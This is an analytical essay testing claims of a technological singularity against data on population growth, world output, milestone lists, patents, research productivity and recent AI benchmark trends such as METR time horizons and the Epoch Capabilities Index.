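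A high rate of change doesn't guarantee that the change is important. The fastest change in Perreault's sample was in the length of iron and steel projectile points from Saskatchewan, at 614,969 darwins, nearly twice the rate for computers. We can infer little from the projectile points' rate about how much hunting improved. Computers are remarkable because they have sustained a high rate through many doublings.

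### What one earlier jump can show

The step from animals to people supports part of Vinge's argument. It shows that a new mechanism can solve problems far faster than natural selection does, and there may be other mechanisms faster than human thought. But we can't learn from a single example how common such jumps are, how large they tend to be or how long they take. A series of earlier jumps would be better evidence, and people who list milestones from the origin of life onwards claim to have found such a series.

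Even this one jump was slow to take effect. In *Hominid evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (2011) divided human evolution into a phase of brain growth and a faster phase of technological change, which began when our species emerged a few hundred thousand years ago. He estimated that the human population grew by only a few people a year at the start of this second phase, compared with nearly a hundred million a year in recent times. Those early people could probably already run "what-ifs" in their heads, but the ability didn't bring rapid progress until much later. People also had to increase in number and pass on what they learned. Machines may need less time for this, because one machine can copy what another has learned.

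Carter also argued that the second phase could not keep accelerating. For most of human history, the population's percentage growth rate rose as the population got larger, and by about 2000 the timescale of that growth had shortened to roughly one human generation, about 20 years. People can't reproduce much faster than that. Carter's wider theory depends on some loose numerical coincidences, but this limit follows from simple biology. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier acceleration alone would have missed it. AI systems don't have this limit, but they could run into others that aren't visible in their past growth.

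A computer model by Turney shows a similar pattern on a small scale. He simulated a population of 2,000 individuals adapting to a target that kept changing. Half of each individual's genes had no effect on its fitness and controlled only whether the other genes could mutate. The share of genes that could mutate rose from about half to 95%, and the population adapted more within each period as a result. Selection had made later selection more effective, without any foresight. The share then stopped rising because mutation offset further gains. Turney believed that evolvability could increase without limit if the genome could also grow, but he didn't test this.

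### Yudkowsky's argument from the human brain

Yudkowsky instead concluded from human evolution that better ways of thinking mattered more than speed, pointing out that the species that dominates the planet does not have the fastest neurons. He also considered how much harder each further gain in intelligence was to evolve. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, he argued, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

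Because these fossils could be dismissed as arbitrary markers, Yudkowsky added an argument based on the brain's size and energy use. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had little value, mutations that let a brain do the same work with less tissue should have led to smaller brains. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew. He concluded that better wiring had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

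His third argument comes from genetics. A new mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, so a 3% advantage gives a chance of about 6%. If improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, most of them would have died out and evolution would have stalled. This is good evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but s measures reproductive success rather than intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a tiny mental improvement can bring a large reproductive advantage if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer.

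Yudkowsky then imagined an intelligent machine doing the work that natural selection had done. Evolution made the human brain more intelligent, but that intelligence did not improve the process of evolution. A machine that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning as it improved. He expected that a machine too weak to make useful improvements would get stuck, while one above some level of ability would improve faster and faster.

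The outcome depends on how intelligence increases with design effort. In a simple model, intelligence is proportional to all the design effort so far. If natural selection supplies the same effort every year, intelligence grows linearly. If the machine supplies the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. Its doubling time is then constant, which is not enough to cross the feedback threshold. Doubling times would shrink only if the returns were better than proportional. Yudkowsky thought brain growth looked linear or slightly faster, but he accepted that selection for intelligence had probably strengthened over time, which could explain any extra speed. The fossil record is therefore compatible with ordinary exponential growth.

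Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may also come from a gain that can happen only once. Humans have language and live in much larger numbers, so their knowledge builds up across generations. If most of our advantage came from starting to accumulate knowledge this way, a machine that already has access to human knowledge can't gain the same advantage again. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously but replied that humans may have barely crossed the threshold, since we can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, and that other thresholds probably lie ahead. Both claims are plausible, but they concern minds that nobody has observed, so we can't infer from human evolution how large the remaining gains are.

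It is also uncertain whether engineers face the same difficulties as evolution. Yudkowsky argued that they should have an easier time because they can plan ahead. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate stages are little use, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. Even if every step is easier for engineers, some may be only slightly easier. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who need eighty years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach human level. He said this would astonish him but didn't consider it impossible.

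Critics of these arguments answer that faster simulation does not replace experiment. Natural selection tests a wing in real air, so the test can't get the physics wrong. A simulation in a brain or a computer can be no more accurate than its model, and running a wrong model a thousand times faster only produces the wrong answer sooner. Yudkowsky agreed that some sciences depend heavily on equipment, and wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he replied that most laboratories shut down overnight so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that in most fields the researchers are the bottleneck. That is true at the speed people think now, but laboratory staff who thought a thousand times faster would spend most of their time waiting for their instruments, even with the instruments running all night.

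## What the long-run record of growth suggests

The jump from natural selection to human thought is a single case, so researchers looking for a longer series have turned to estimates of world population and world output, and to lists of turning points that begin with the first stars. Over most of these records, population and output grew at increasing rates and the turning points came closer together. People have fitted curves to all three that reach infinity in this century. The population curve, which is the oldest, has already failed, for reasons that also bear on the others.

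### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the hyperbola C/(t* − t), with t* in mid-November 2026. The margin of error on t* was five and a half years either way, and the choice of day was partly a joke. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

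Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying once they crowd one another, but people can cooperate. Von Foerster's team based the curve on the assumption that people get better at cooperating as their numbers rise, so a larger population grows faster in percentage terms. In the simple version that Carter uses, the yearly growth rate is the population divided by about 200 billion. A population of three billion then grows by 1.5% a year, and one of six billion by 3%.

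Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, compared the formula with what happened. The growth rates in the last column follow from the formula.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1990 | 5.0 | over 5 | 2.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% a year |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 | 114% a year |

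This forecast was excellent for about thirty years. According to Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found in an October 2026 essay in *Science* that it was more accurate than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

Accounts differ on when population left the curve. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, puts the break at about 1970. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. They can both be right, because the percentage growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's 1960 paper, and then fell while the formula's kept rising, but population was already so far ahead that the formula took another three decades to catch up. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen,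 quoted in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), says von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding.

Even a large departure from a growth formula can be easy to miss. In 2011, Carter wrote that no significant deviation from the formula for world population was clearly observable yet. By then the formula gave 11.6 billion people, but the actual population was about 7 billion.

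Population left the curve because people chose to have fewer children. Pielke links the change to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. According to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), average births per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster's team wanted governments to set up a "peoplo-stat" that would roughly halve the birth rate. The birth rate has fallen to slightly under half its 1960 level without one, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

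World population grew by 0.91% in 2025, according to World Bank data in World Report Now's *Population growth by country*. At that rate it would double in 76 years, and the rate is still falling.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, population rose with technology for most of history, because any gain in food production led to more surviving children until income per person fell back near subsistence. Technology also rose with population, because each person has a small chance of having a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. A population twice as large therefore has twice as many inventors, and its technology improves at twice the percentage rate.

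Together, these assumptions give von Foerster's equation. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, N, and population keeps in step with technology, then the growth rate of N is also proportional to N. Neither assumption alone produces hyperbolic growth. In this model, technology grows exponentially if the number of inventors is fixed, and population stays constant if technology does.

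Kremer also tested his model in a way that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By 1500 the largest, in Africa, Europe and Asia, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, as his model predicts. The sample is small, though, and the regions differed in their crops and animals, which could account for some of the ranking.

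New ideas still raise output, but since birth rates fell, people have taken the gains as higher income instead of larger families. More output therefore no longer leads to more inventors, except where a country moves a larger share of its people into research, and that share can't rise for ever.

AI might repair the link. *1960*, a blog post (Alexander, 2019), argues that AI could turn money into researchers. If a company can buy research labour by building computers, more output would again lead to more ideas, and more ideas to more output, without anyone having to have more children. The loop could also run much faster than before, since it wouldn't have to wait for people to grow up.

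Kendiukhov, an economist, worked out a version for AI research alone. While people do the engineering, AI improves in proportion to its current level, which gives exponential growth. Once AI is as capable as its engineers and replaces them, its level enters the equation twice, as the thing being improved and as the skill of the improver, which gives the equation the same form as von Foerster's. Kendiukhov's example assumes that AI starts a hundred times below the human level and doubles every 18 months. It would then take about ten years to reach the human level and only 2.2 more to reach infinity. He used processor speed to measure intelligence, so the twelve-year total is not a reliable forecast. The equation would change form even with a different measure, provided that ideas don't become much harder to find.

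### Hyperbolas and growth modes in world output

Estimates of world output show a similar acceleration. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) models output as growing at a rate proportional to output times population. Earlier researchers had noticed that output was roughly proportional to the square of population. Combining these relationships makes the percentage growth rate proportional to the square root of output, so output follows a hyperbola of the form C/(t* − t)². The curve fitted to data from the year 700 to 2018 reaches infinity in about 2048.

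They report that the model also gives roughly the right growth for the years after 2018, 3.6% a year against an actual 3%. But the calculation omits a factor of two. The growth rate of a curve of the form C/(t* − t)² is 2/(t* − t), which with their own figures is about 7% in 2018, more than twice the growth rate of the world economy.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds random shocks to the hyperbolic model of growth. Because the size of output affects its later growth, a lucky or unlucky century has lasting effects. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047 when fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE. It did not predict the slow growth of recent decades, when growth should have been speeding up. Random shocks could explain the discrepancy, but our best data come from those decades. The median is close to Bellina's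 date of 2048, but this is not independent support because both fits rely on much the same history.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead describes the economy as moving through long periods of steady growth, with a jump to a faster rate between them. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and roughly every 900 years under farming, and it has doubled about every 15 years under industry. Growth in each period was on the order of a hundred times faster than in the one before, and output multiplied a few hundred times before the next period began.

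Hanson tentatively inferred that another mode might begin within about a century, with a doubling time of days rather than years. If a 15-year doubling time shrank by a factor of 100, to 55 days, output would grow about a hundredfold in a year, far beyond explosive growth. But the inference rests on two earlier jumps of different sizes. By these figures, growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. The pattern does not show what would cause a third jump, although AI is an obvious candidate.

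A hyperbola and a series of exponentials can fit the past equally well because estimates of population and output before about 1500 are few, and most are rough guesses. If growth is hyperbolic, it should now be visibly faster each decade. Under Hanson's exponential modes, growth should be steady until a new mode begins, so today's 3% growth is no evidence against a later jump.

The recent record fits the modes better, and so does one of Birchenall's examples, as Nautilus reports it. Somebody in 200 BCE who extrapolated the population growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Growth sped up with farming and then fell short of its own trend, which is hard to fit with a single curve covering all of history. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) also treats industrialisation as a break. He dates its start to about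 1700 and describes a growth spiral afterwards.

### Lists of milestones

Milestone lists cover far more time. One, compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis and used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, has 27 "canonical milestones", from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet. Another, by the physicist Alexander Panov, has 20 "biological phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Researchers turn a list into a rate by dividing 1 by the number of years between neighbouring events. Modis's list dates agriculture to about 11,000 years ago and the wheel and writing to about 4,900 years ago, so the rate between them was one milestone in 6,100 years.

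Bellina and colleagues quote a formula for the canonical list from earlier work by Andrey Korotayev and others:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This gives one milestone every 258 years in 1500, one every 63 years in 1900, one every 14 years in 2000, and slightly more than one a year by the end of 2026. Each milestone shortens the time left before 2029 by the same proportion, so after twenty more only about an hour would remain.

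These milestones are supposed to be on the scale of agriculture, writing or the Industrial Revolution. If we date the last one on the list, the Internet, to 1995, the formula puts the next five in about 2008, 2016, 2021, 2024 and early 2026. Generative AI may turn out to belong on the list, but it is very hard to find four others. Inventions such as the smartphone or the mRNA vaccine can easily be matched to the dates, but mainly because every recent year has offered something new. Panov's series has a similar formula, 1.886/(2027 − t), which requires nearly four transitions a year by mid-2026, and nobody has suggested what they were.

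A defender could reply that people recognise a great transition only afterwards. Few people in 1780 knew that they were living through an industrial revolution, and farming took thousands of years to spread. That is a fair reason not to expect each milestone to appear in the same year's growth statistics. It doesn't make the formula useful for prediction, though, because if nobody can recognise a milestone for fifty years, nobody could use the formula to predict anything before 2029.

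The apparent acceleration may also come from how the lists were compiled. Turney warns that we have better records of the recent past, and this matters especially here because the compiler decides what counts as a milestone. Nine of the 27 canonical milestones fall in the last 11,000 years, and only four in the first nine billion years. Any compiler who considers events less important the longer ago they happened will find a singularity near their own time. If somebody in 1900 had listed events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier, each gap would be a tenth of the one before, and a hyperbola fitted to the events would reach infinity in about 1900.

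Modis and Panov chose different events and still arrived at dates only two years apart, which counts in favour of the lists. But both were writing around the turn of this century and drew on the same general picture of history, so they could easily share a bias. Population and output are better evidence because they also accelerated and don't depend on a choice of events, even if the ancient totals are uncertain. They support the general claim of acceleration up to the twentieth century, but not a date of 2029.

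The dates change a great deal when someone repeats the fit. Bellina and colleagues got 2058 for the canonical list, give or take 18 years, and 2016 for Panov's list, a year that had already passed when they published. For population, their 2025 fit gave 2084, which is 58 years later than von Foerster's date from 1960. Even this later curve has population now growing by about 120 million a year, but actual growth in the early 2020s was about 75 million a year. *End of the world in 2026?* found that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well, with a slightly different exponent.

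The figure of 2058 probably results from a mistake. Bellina's team counted the canonical dates back from 2020, which puts the transistor, the structure of DNA and the start of the Cold War in 1970. All three came about twenty years earlier, so the list must count back from about 2000. Correcting this moves the date of infinity to about 2038.

### Building new things from old ones

Bellina's team also proposed a mechanism for the milestones. New things are often combinations of existing ones, as a car combines an engine with a cart, and the number of possible combinations rises very quickly as elements are added. Ten elements can form 1,023 combinations, counting each element alone, and twenty can form more than a million. If each added element makes a combination less likely to work by a constant factor, then every milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by a fixed amount. In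 the fit to the canonical list, each milestone raises the rate by 67%, which is enough to make the growth hyperbolic.

The idea is plausible for inventions, but the fit doesn't test it, because the researchers chose a form of the model that would produce the curve they already had. Their population model shows how loose the method is. It assumes that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people, which quadruples when population doubles. But having more potential partners in a large country doesn't lead women to have more children, and Kremer's account of why growth sped up is much more convincing. The same approach can produce ordinary exponential growth, as it does for American patents.

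Bellina and colleagues attribute the infinity to treating time as continuous. Milestones arrive one at a time, and a version of their model with separate steps puts the next two in about 2045 and 2065, so the forecast continues past the continuous model's singularity in 2058. Separate steps would keep the model finite at every date if they had a fixed length, but in this forecast each step is the gap between two milestones, and each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before (30 years, then 20, then 13). However many gaps there are, they add up to less than 90 years. The stepwise forecast therefore also implies infinitely many milestones by a finite date, a few decades after 2058.

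This version fits recent experience better. With the twenty-year correction, it predicts one milestone between 1995 and about 2025 and the next around 2045. Generative AI could plausibly be the first of these, whereas the formula with 2029 in it requires at least four more. But one event in thirty years can't confirm an acceleration by itself, particularly as the last two gaps in the canonical series, 50 and 45 years, are almost the same length.

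### S-curves and Nordmann's grandmother

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2013), he argued that growth processes follow S-curves and that the rate of change will therefore peak and then decline. We can't determine an S-curve's final height from its early part.

A simple S-curve fits recent population figures well but earlier ones badly. As Carter pointed out, an S-curve starts out exponential, whereas the percentage growth rate of past populations rose over time. If population had always grown at 2% a year, roughly its rate in the 1960s, the 3 billion people of 1960 would trace back to a single person in about the year 870. Growth must therefore have accelerated over a long period, which one S-curve can't describe. A chain of S-curves can, with each new technology starting a new curve as the last one flattens. But that makes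 Modis's argument much weaker, because such a chain looks much like Hanson's modes, and nothing rules out another, faster curve.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) doubted that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the information age, the contraceptive pill, men on the moon "with little to come of it", and a great deal of biotechnology and nanotechnology that had not yet affected him. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and thought it a mistake to treat that rise as a measure of technology.

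It is as easy to choose two lifetimes selectively as 27 milestones. Other people of Nordmann's age could make their own long list of changes, including medical scanners, mobile phones and the Internet. But child mortality is a better measure than a list because it gives a definite number to check. Nordmann's view that change was no faster after 1960 than before agrees with the figures for population growth. It is also consistent with a much longer acceleration that ended around 1960.

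Nordmann also objected to extrapolation itself. Moore's law held for decades partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and they never denied that it would run into physical limits. He scorned people who applied the same curve to other fields. In 2002, patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain implant or similar device, and by 2006 they could send 40, about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that the real limit was the intense concentration the patients needed. The links were still slower than speech in 2020, but he was too pessimistic about the limit. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, decoded 62 words a minute from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly, a little under half the speed of ordinary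 conversation.

Von Foerster's equation supports Nordmann's argument better than any of his own examples. It fitted two thousand years of data and then failed within a lifetime, because greater prosperity stopped leading to more births. In 1960, a close look at birth rates in the richest countries might have revealed this, but studying the curve would not have. The same caution applies to people who expect no singularity because the economy has grown by about 3% a year for decades, since they are also extrapolating, and from a much shorter record.

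## How fast technology is changing now

### World output and output per person

In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, projected that the world economy would grow by 3.2% that year and by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Global Times' *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecasts were similar, at 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be a little over nine times the current rate.

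Both organisations raised their 2026 forecasts late in the year, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI. They still expected growth to slow from 2025's 3.5%, but by less than they had previously forecast. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that the IMF sees the world economy as neither simply slowing nor accelerating. Growth has shifted towards countries that supply the AI boom and away from those hurt by the energy shock that followed war in the Middle East. Even if the growth rate rose by 0.1 percentage points every year, as the OECD expects it to between 2026 and 2027, it would take nearly 270 years to reach 30%.

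Someone who expects explosive growth can fairly reply that it is too early to see it in these figures. Much of AI's present effect on growth is construction, because a new data centre counts towards output as soon as a company builds it, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. In The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock*, the OECD's chief economist cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of people used AI for work every day. Most firms that had adopted it had not reorganised their work around it. Factory owners took about forty years to rearrange their plants around electric motors, and an observer could have learned very little about their eventual effect from the first decade's growth figures.

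Output per person is a closer measure of technology than total output, which also grows with population. Cormann (2025), in *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities*, puts the growth of potential output per person in OECD countries at 1.4% a year, down from about 2.2% in the late 1990s. At these rates, the doubling time has lengthened from 32 years to 50. Potential output is what an economy could produce without booms or recessions. Potential output per person also depends on the share of people who work, so it isn't a pure measure of productivity. World population grows by less than 1% a year, so explosive growth would require output per person to rise by about 29% a year, roughly twenty times the current OECD rate.

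These statistics miss some progress. A free map on a phone can lower measured output if people stop buying paper ones. But if output per person were rising by 29% a year and statisticians recorded only 1.4%, they would be missing about 95% of the improvement in living standards. People would surely have noticed such a rapid improvement.

### Improvement rates in 1,757 technologies

An economy-wide average covers both computer chips and haircuts, so it can hide fast progress in particular fields. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted almost all US patents into 1,757 domains, each a set of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific knowledge.

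Singh's team could not measure performance in most of these domains. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* explains that earlier researchers had done so for only 30, and that hardly anyone had taken such measurements over long periods in software and clinical medicine. The team instead predicted the rates from how central a domain's patents are in the network of citations between patents, because technologies with more central patents tend to improve faster. The doubling times in the table follow from the yearly rates.

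| Domain | Improvement per year | Performance doubles about every |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest: mechanical hair and wrinkle removal | 2% | 35 years |
| Upper limit for over 60% of domains | 12.5% | 6 years |
| Average of all domains | 19.2% | 4 years |
| Integrated chips | 36.5% | 2.2 years |
| Fastest: systems for exchanging information across several channels | 216% | 7 months |

A few very fast domains pull up the average. Nearly 83% of domains improve by less than 25% a year, and only 201, about 11%, improve faster than chips. Magee told MIT News that most of these faster-improving domains are based on software and algorithms. He gave the rate for chips as 42% a year, close to what a doubling every two years implies. Even fewer domains would exceed that rate.

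"A century in a decade" would require a tenfold speed-up. An ordinary technology that now improves by 12.5% a year would have to double every seven months instead of every six years, which means improving by about 225% a year. That is slightly more than the 216% predicted for the fastest of the 1,757 domains in the published paper, and slightly less than the 228.8% predicted in the 2020 preprint. The estimates are based on patents from 1976 to 2015, which predate nearly all of today's AI.

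Even the slower rates are high by the standards of the arrowheads and pots that Perreault studied. A sustained 12.5% a year is about 118,000 darwins, roughly five times his typical one-year rate for artefacts and more than fifty times his rate over fifty years. His data could not provide this fairer comparison, which measures how well a technology works rather than how big it is. Computers improve faster than other modern technologies, but only by a factor of about three.

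Within each domain, the rate stayed roughly constant over time. The typical technology therefore improves exponentially and does not meet the feedback condition. An average across technologies can still accelerate. If one technology improves by 10% a year and another by 40%, and both start with a performance of 100, their total grows by 25% in the first year. After ten years, the faster one makes up most of the total, which is then growing by 37.5% a year, even though neither technology has sped up. The total can never grow faster than 40% a year, so this kind of acceleration doesn't lead to a singularity.

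### More researchers for the same progress

Keeping these rates constant has taken more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), defines research productivity as a field's rate of progress divided by its number of researchers. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18. For the whole American economy, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

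The usual explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. If so, the difficulty of finding new ones depends on how far technology has advanced, not on the date. To keep up today's pace, the country must double its research effort every 13 years. Advancing ten times as fast would require ten times the effort at once. The easy ideas would also run out ten times as quickly, so the effort would then have to double about every 16 months. No country could train people that fast, which is why it matters so much to the argument whether machines could do the research.

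Bloom's team measured progress in percentages. If they had counted transistors added per researcher instead, they would have found that research productivity has soared. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with 50 billion means adding 50 billion. Percentages are still the better choice for economic questions, since nobody would say that the industry had sped up merely because each doubling starts from a larger number.

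The AI researcher François Chollet had described a similar pattern earlier, but he thought the results were even poorer. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argued that exponentially growing resources had produced only linear progress. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then about every 15 years, or roughly tenfold every 50 years. Yet nobody thinks we understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and Chollet suspected that physicists had made slightly less progress between those dates than in the 50 years before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he thought our libraries of algorithms were only a few times better.

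To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another with the same amount of effort available, and each made the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that this effort allowed. On average the first researcher earned 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet took this to be an exponential decline, but in an exponential decline each researcher would earn the same fraction of the previous one's points, so the third would have earned about 120. The simulation shows, unsurprisingly, that early arrivals do best when discoveries are limited in number, and Chollet admitted that he hadn't tested it against data.

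He later added a link to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had asked scientists to compare the importance of pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. The scientists did not rate recent discoveries much higher than those of the early twentieth century, and in physics they preferred the older ones, although far more people now work in science. This is better evidence than the simulation, but it still depends on opinion, and the importance of a discovery may take decades to become clear.

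Chollet and Bloom agree that the inputs have grown exponentially. They differ about the output because they measure different things. If each doubling of a chip's performance feels like one step forward, then performance grows exponentially while the number of steps grows linearly. Neither account gives evidence that the growth rate of technology is rising.

### What patents can show

Patents seem to offer a way to count inventions without judging their importance. *When will the technological singularity occur?* (Baird, 2013) cites the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who found that the United States issued about 350 patents per million people around 1915 but only 250 by 1995. In his 2005 paper, Huebner also counted important innovations listed in a history of science and technology, and concluded that the number per person worldwide had peaked in the nineteenth century.

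Ray Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of innovations was arbitrary, but the milestone lists Kurzweil had used are open to the same objection. The futurist John Smart replied that innovation increasingly happens inside machines and software, where people who compile such lists don't notice it. A simpler objection is that Huebner divided by population, although the speed of technology depends on the total number of new ideas, as in Kremer's model. Between 1915 and 1995, the American population grew from about 100 million to about 265 million, and on Huebner's figures the yearly number of patents nearly doubled, from about 35,000 to 66,000. His figures per person suggest that the average American became less inventive, or at least less likely to patent anything, but not that technology slowed down.

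The decline also did not last. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office, American inventors received more than 160,000 patents in 2019, about 500 per million people. This doesn't prove that invention has sped up, because changes in the law made it easier to patent software and encouraged companies to file more. Chollet dismissed patent counts, arguing that they measure how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. Singh's team found that the number of patents in a domain was a poor guide to how quickly it improved.

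Patents are still useful, but only for checking for the hyperbolic pattern that people have found in older records. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of American patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it combines, and until 1980 the number of different codes rose by about the same amount each year. In their model, which treats inventions as combinations of technologies, this linear growth in codes is enough for exponential growth in patents but not for a finite-time singularity.

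Baird adds that the height of the world's tallest building has risen roughly linearly, and that the speed record for aircraft had stood for 37 years when he wrote. He concludes that almost any indicator of technology is linear or stagnant. That goes too far, because Singh's team estimated steady percentage gains across more than a thousand domains. Aircraft speed is also a poor choice of indicator, because airlines mostly want cheaper flights rather than faster ones, so engineers have focused on fuel efficiency.

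### AI systems in 2025 and 2026

AI is the clearest exception to these steady rates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. METR defines the system's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon, which requires the system to succeed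 four times out of five.

A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20%, which sets the trend back by only about a month at a doubling time of 89 days. METR's shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. So nobody can tell from the time horizon whether progress sped up or slowed down later in 2026.

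Even if the doubling time were twice as long, the time horizon would reach a working year only about two years later. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach that length in late 2027 if it doubles every 89 days and in late 2029 if it doubles every 196 days. These dates assume that the trend continues well beyond anything METR has measured.

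The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra the pace was about 16 points a year, so the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024.

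On both measures, AI progress sped up around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. If progress were hyperbolic, it should have kept speeding up, but Epoch's index shows no sign of that. The change in 2024 also doesn't show that AI systems had begun to speed up their own development, because companies were buying far more computing power each year, which alone could explain it.

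### Why the scale matters

Whether AI progress counts as accelerating also depends on the units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this with chess. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. If one player is ten times as strong as another, the odds of winning are ten to one (leaving draws aside) and their ratings differ by 400 points. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore becomes about a third stronger each year and doubles its strength every 2.4 years. Its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in strength.

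Epoch's index works in much the same way, since each additional point multiplies a system's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. A steady gain of 15 points a year therefore means that the odds grow exponentially. The zero on Epoch's scale is arbitrary, so dividing 15 by GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 to get 9% a year doesn't give a meaningful growth rate. If Epoch had added 1,000 to every score, the same progress would look like growth of about 1%.

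This complicates the test for feedback, because improvements "of the same size" can either add the same number of units or multiply the total by the same factor. As the chess program gets stronger, it gains each additional 1,000 units of strength faster than the last, but it still takes a year to gain each additional 50 Elo points. Anyone who says that AI is accelerating should therefore name the scale and, if possible, explain why it matters for the question.

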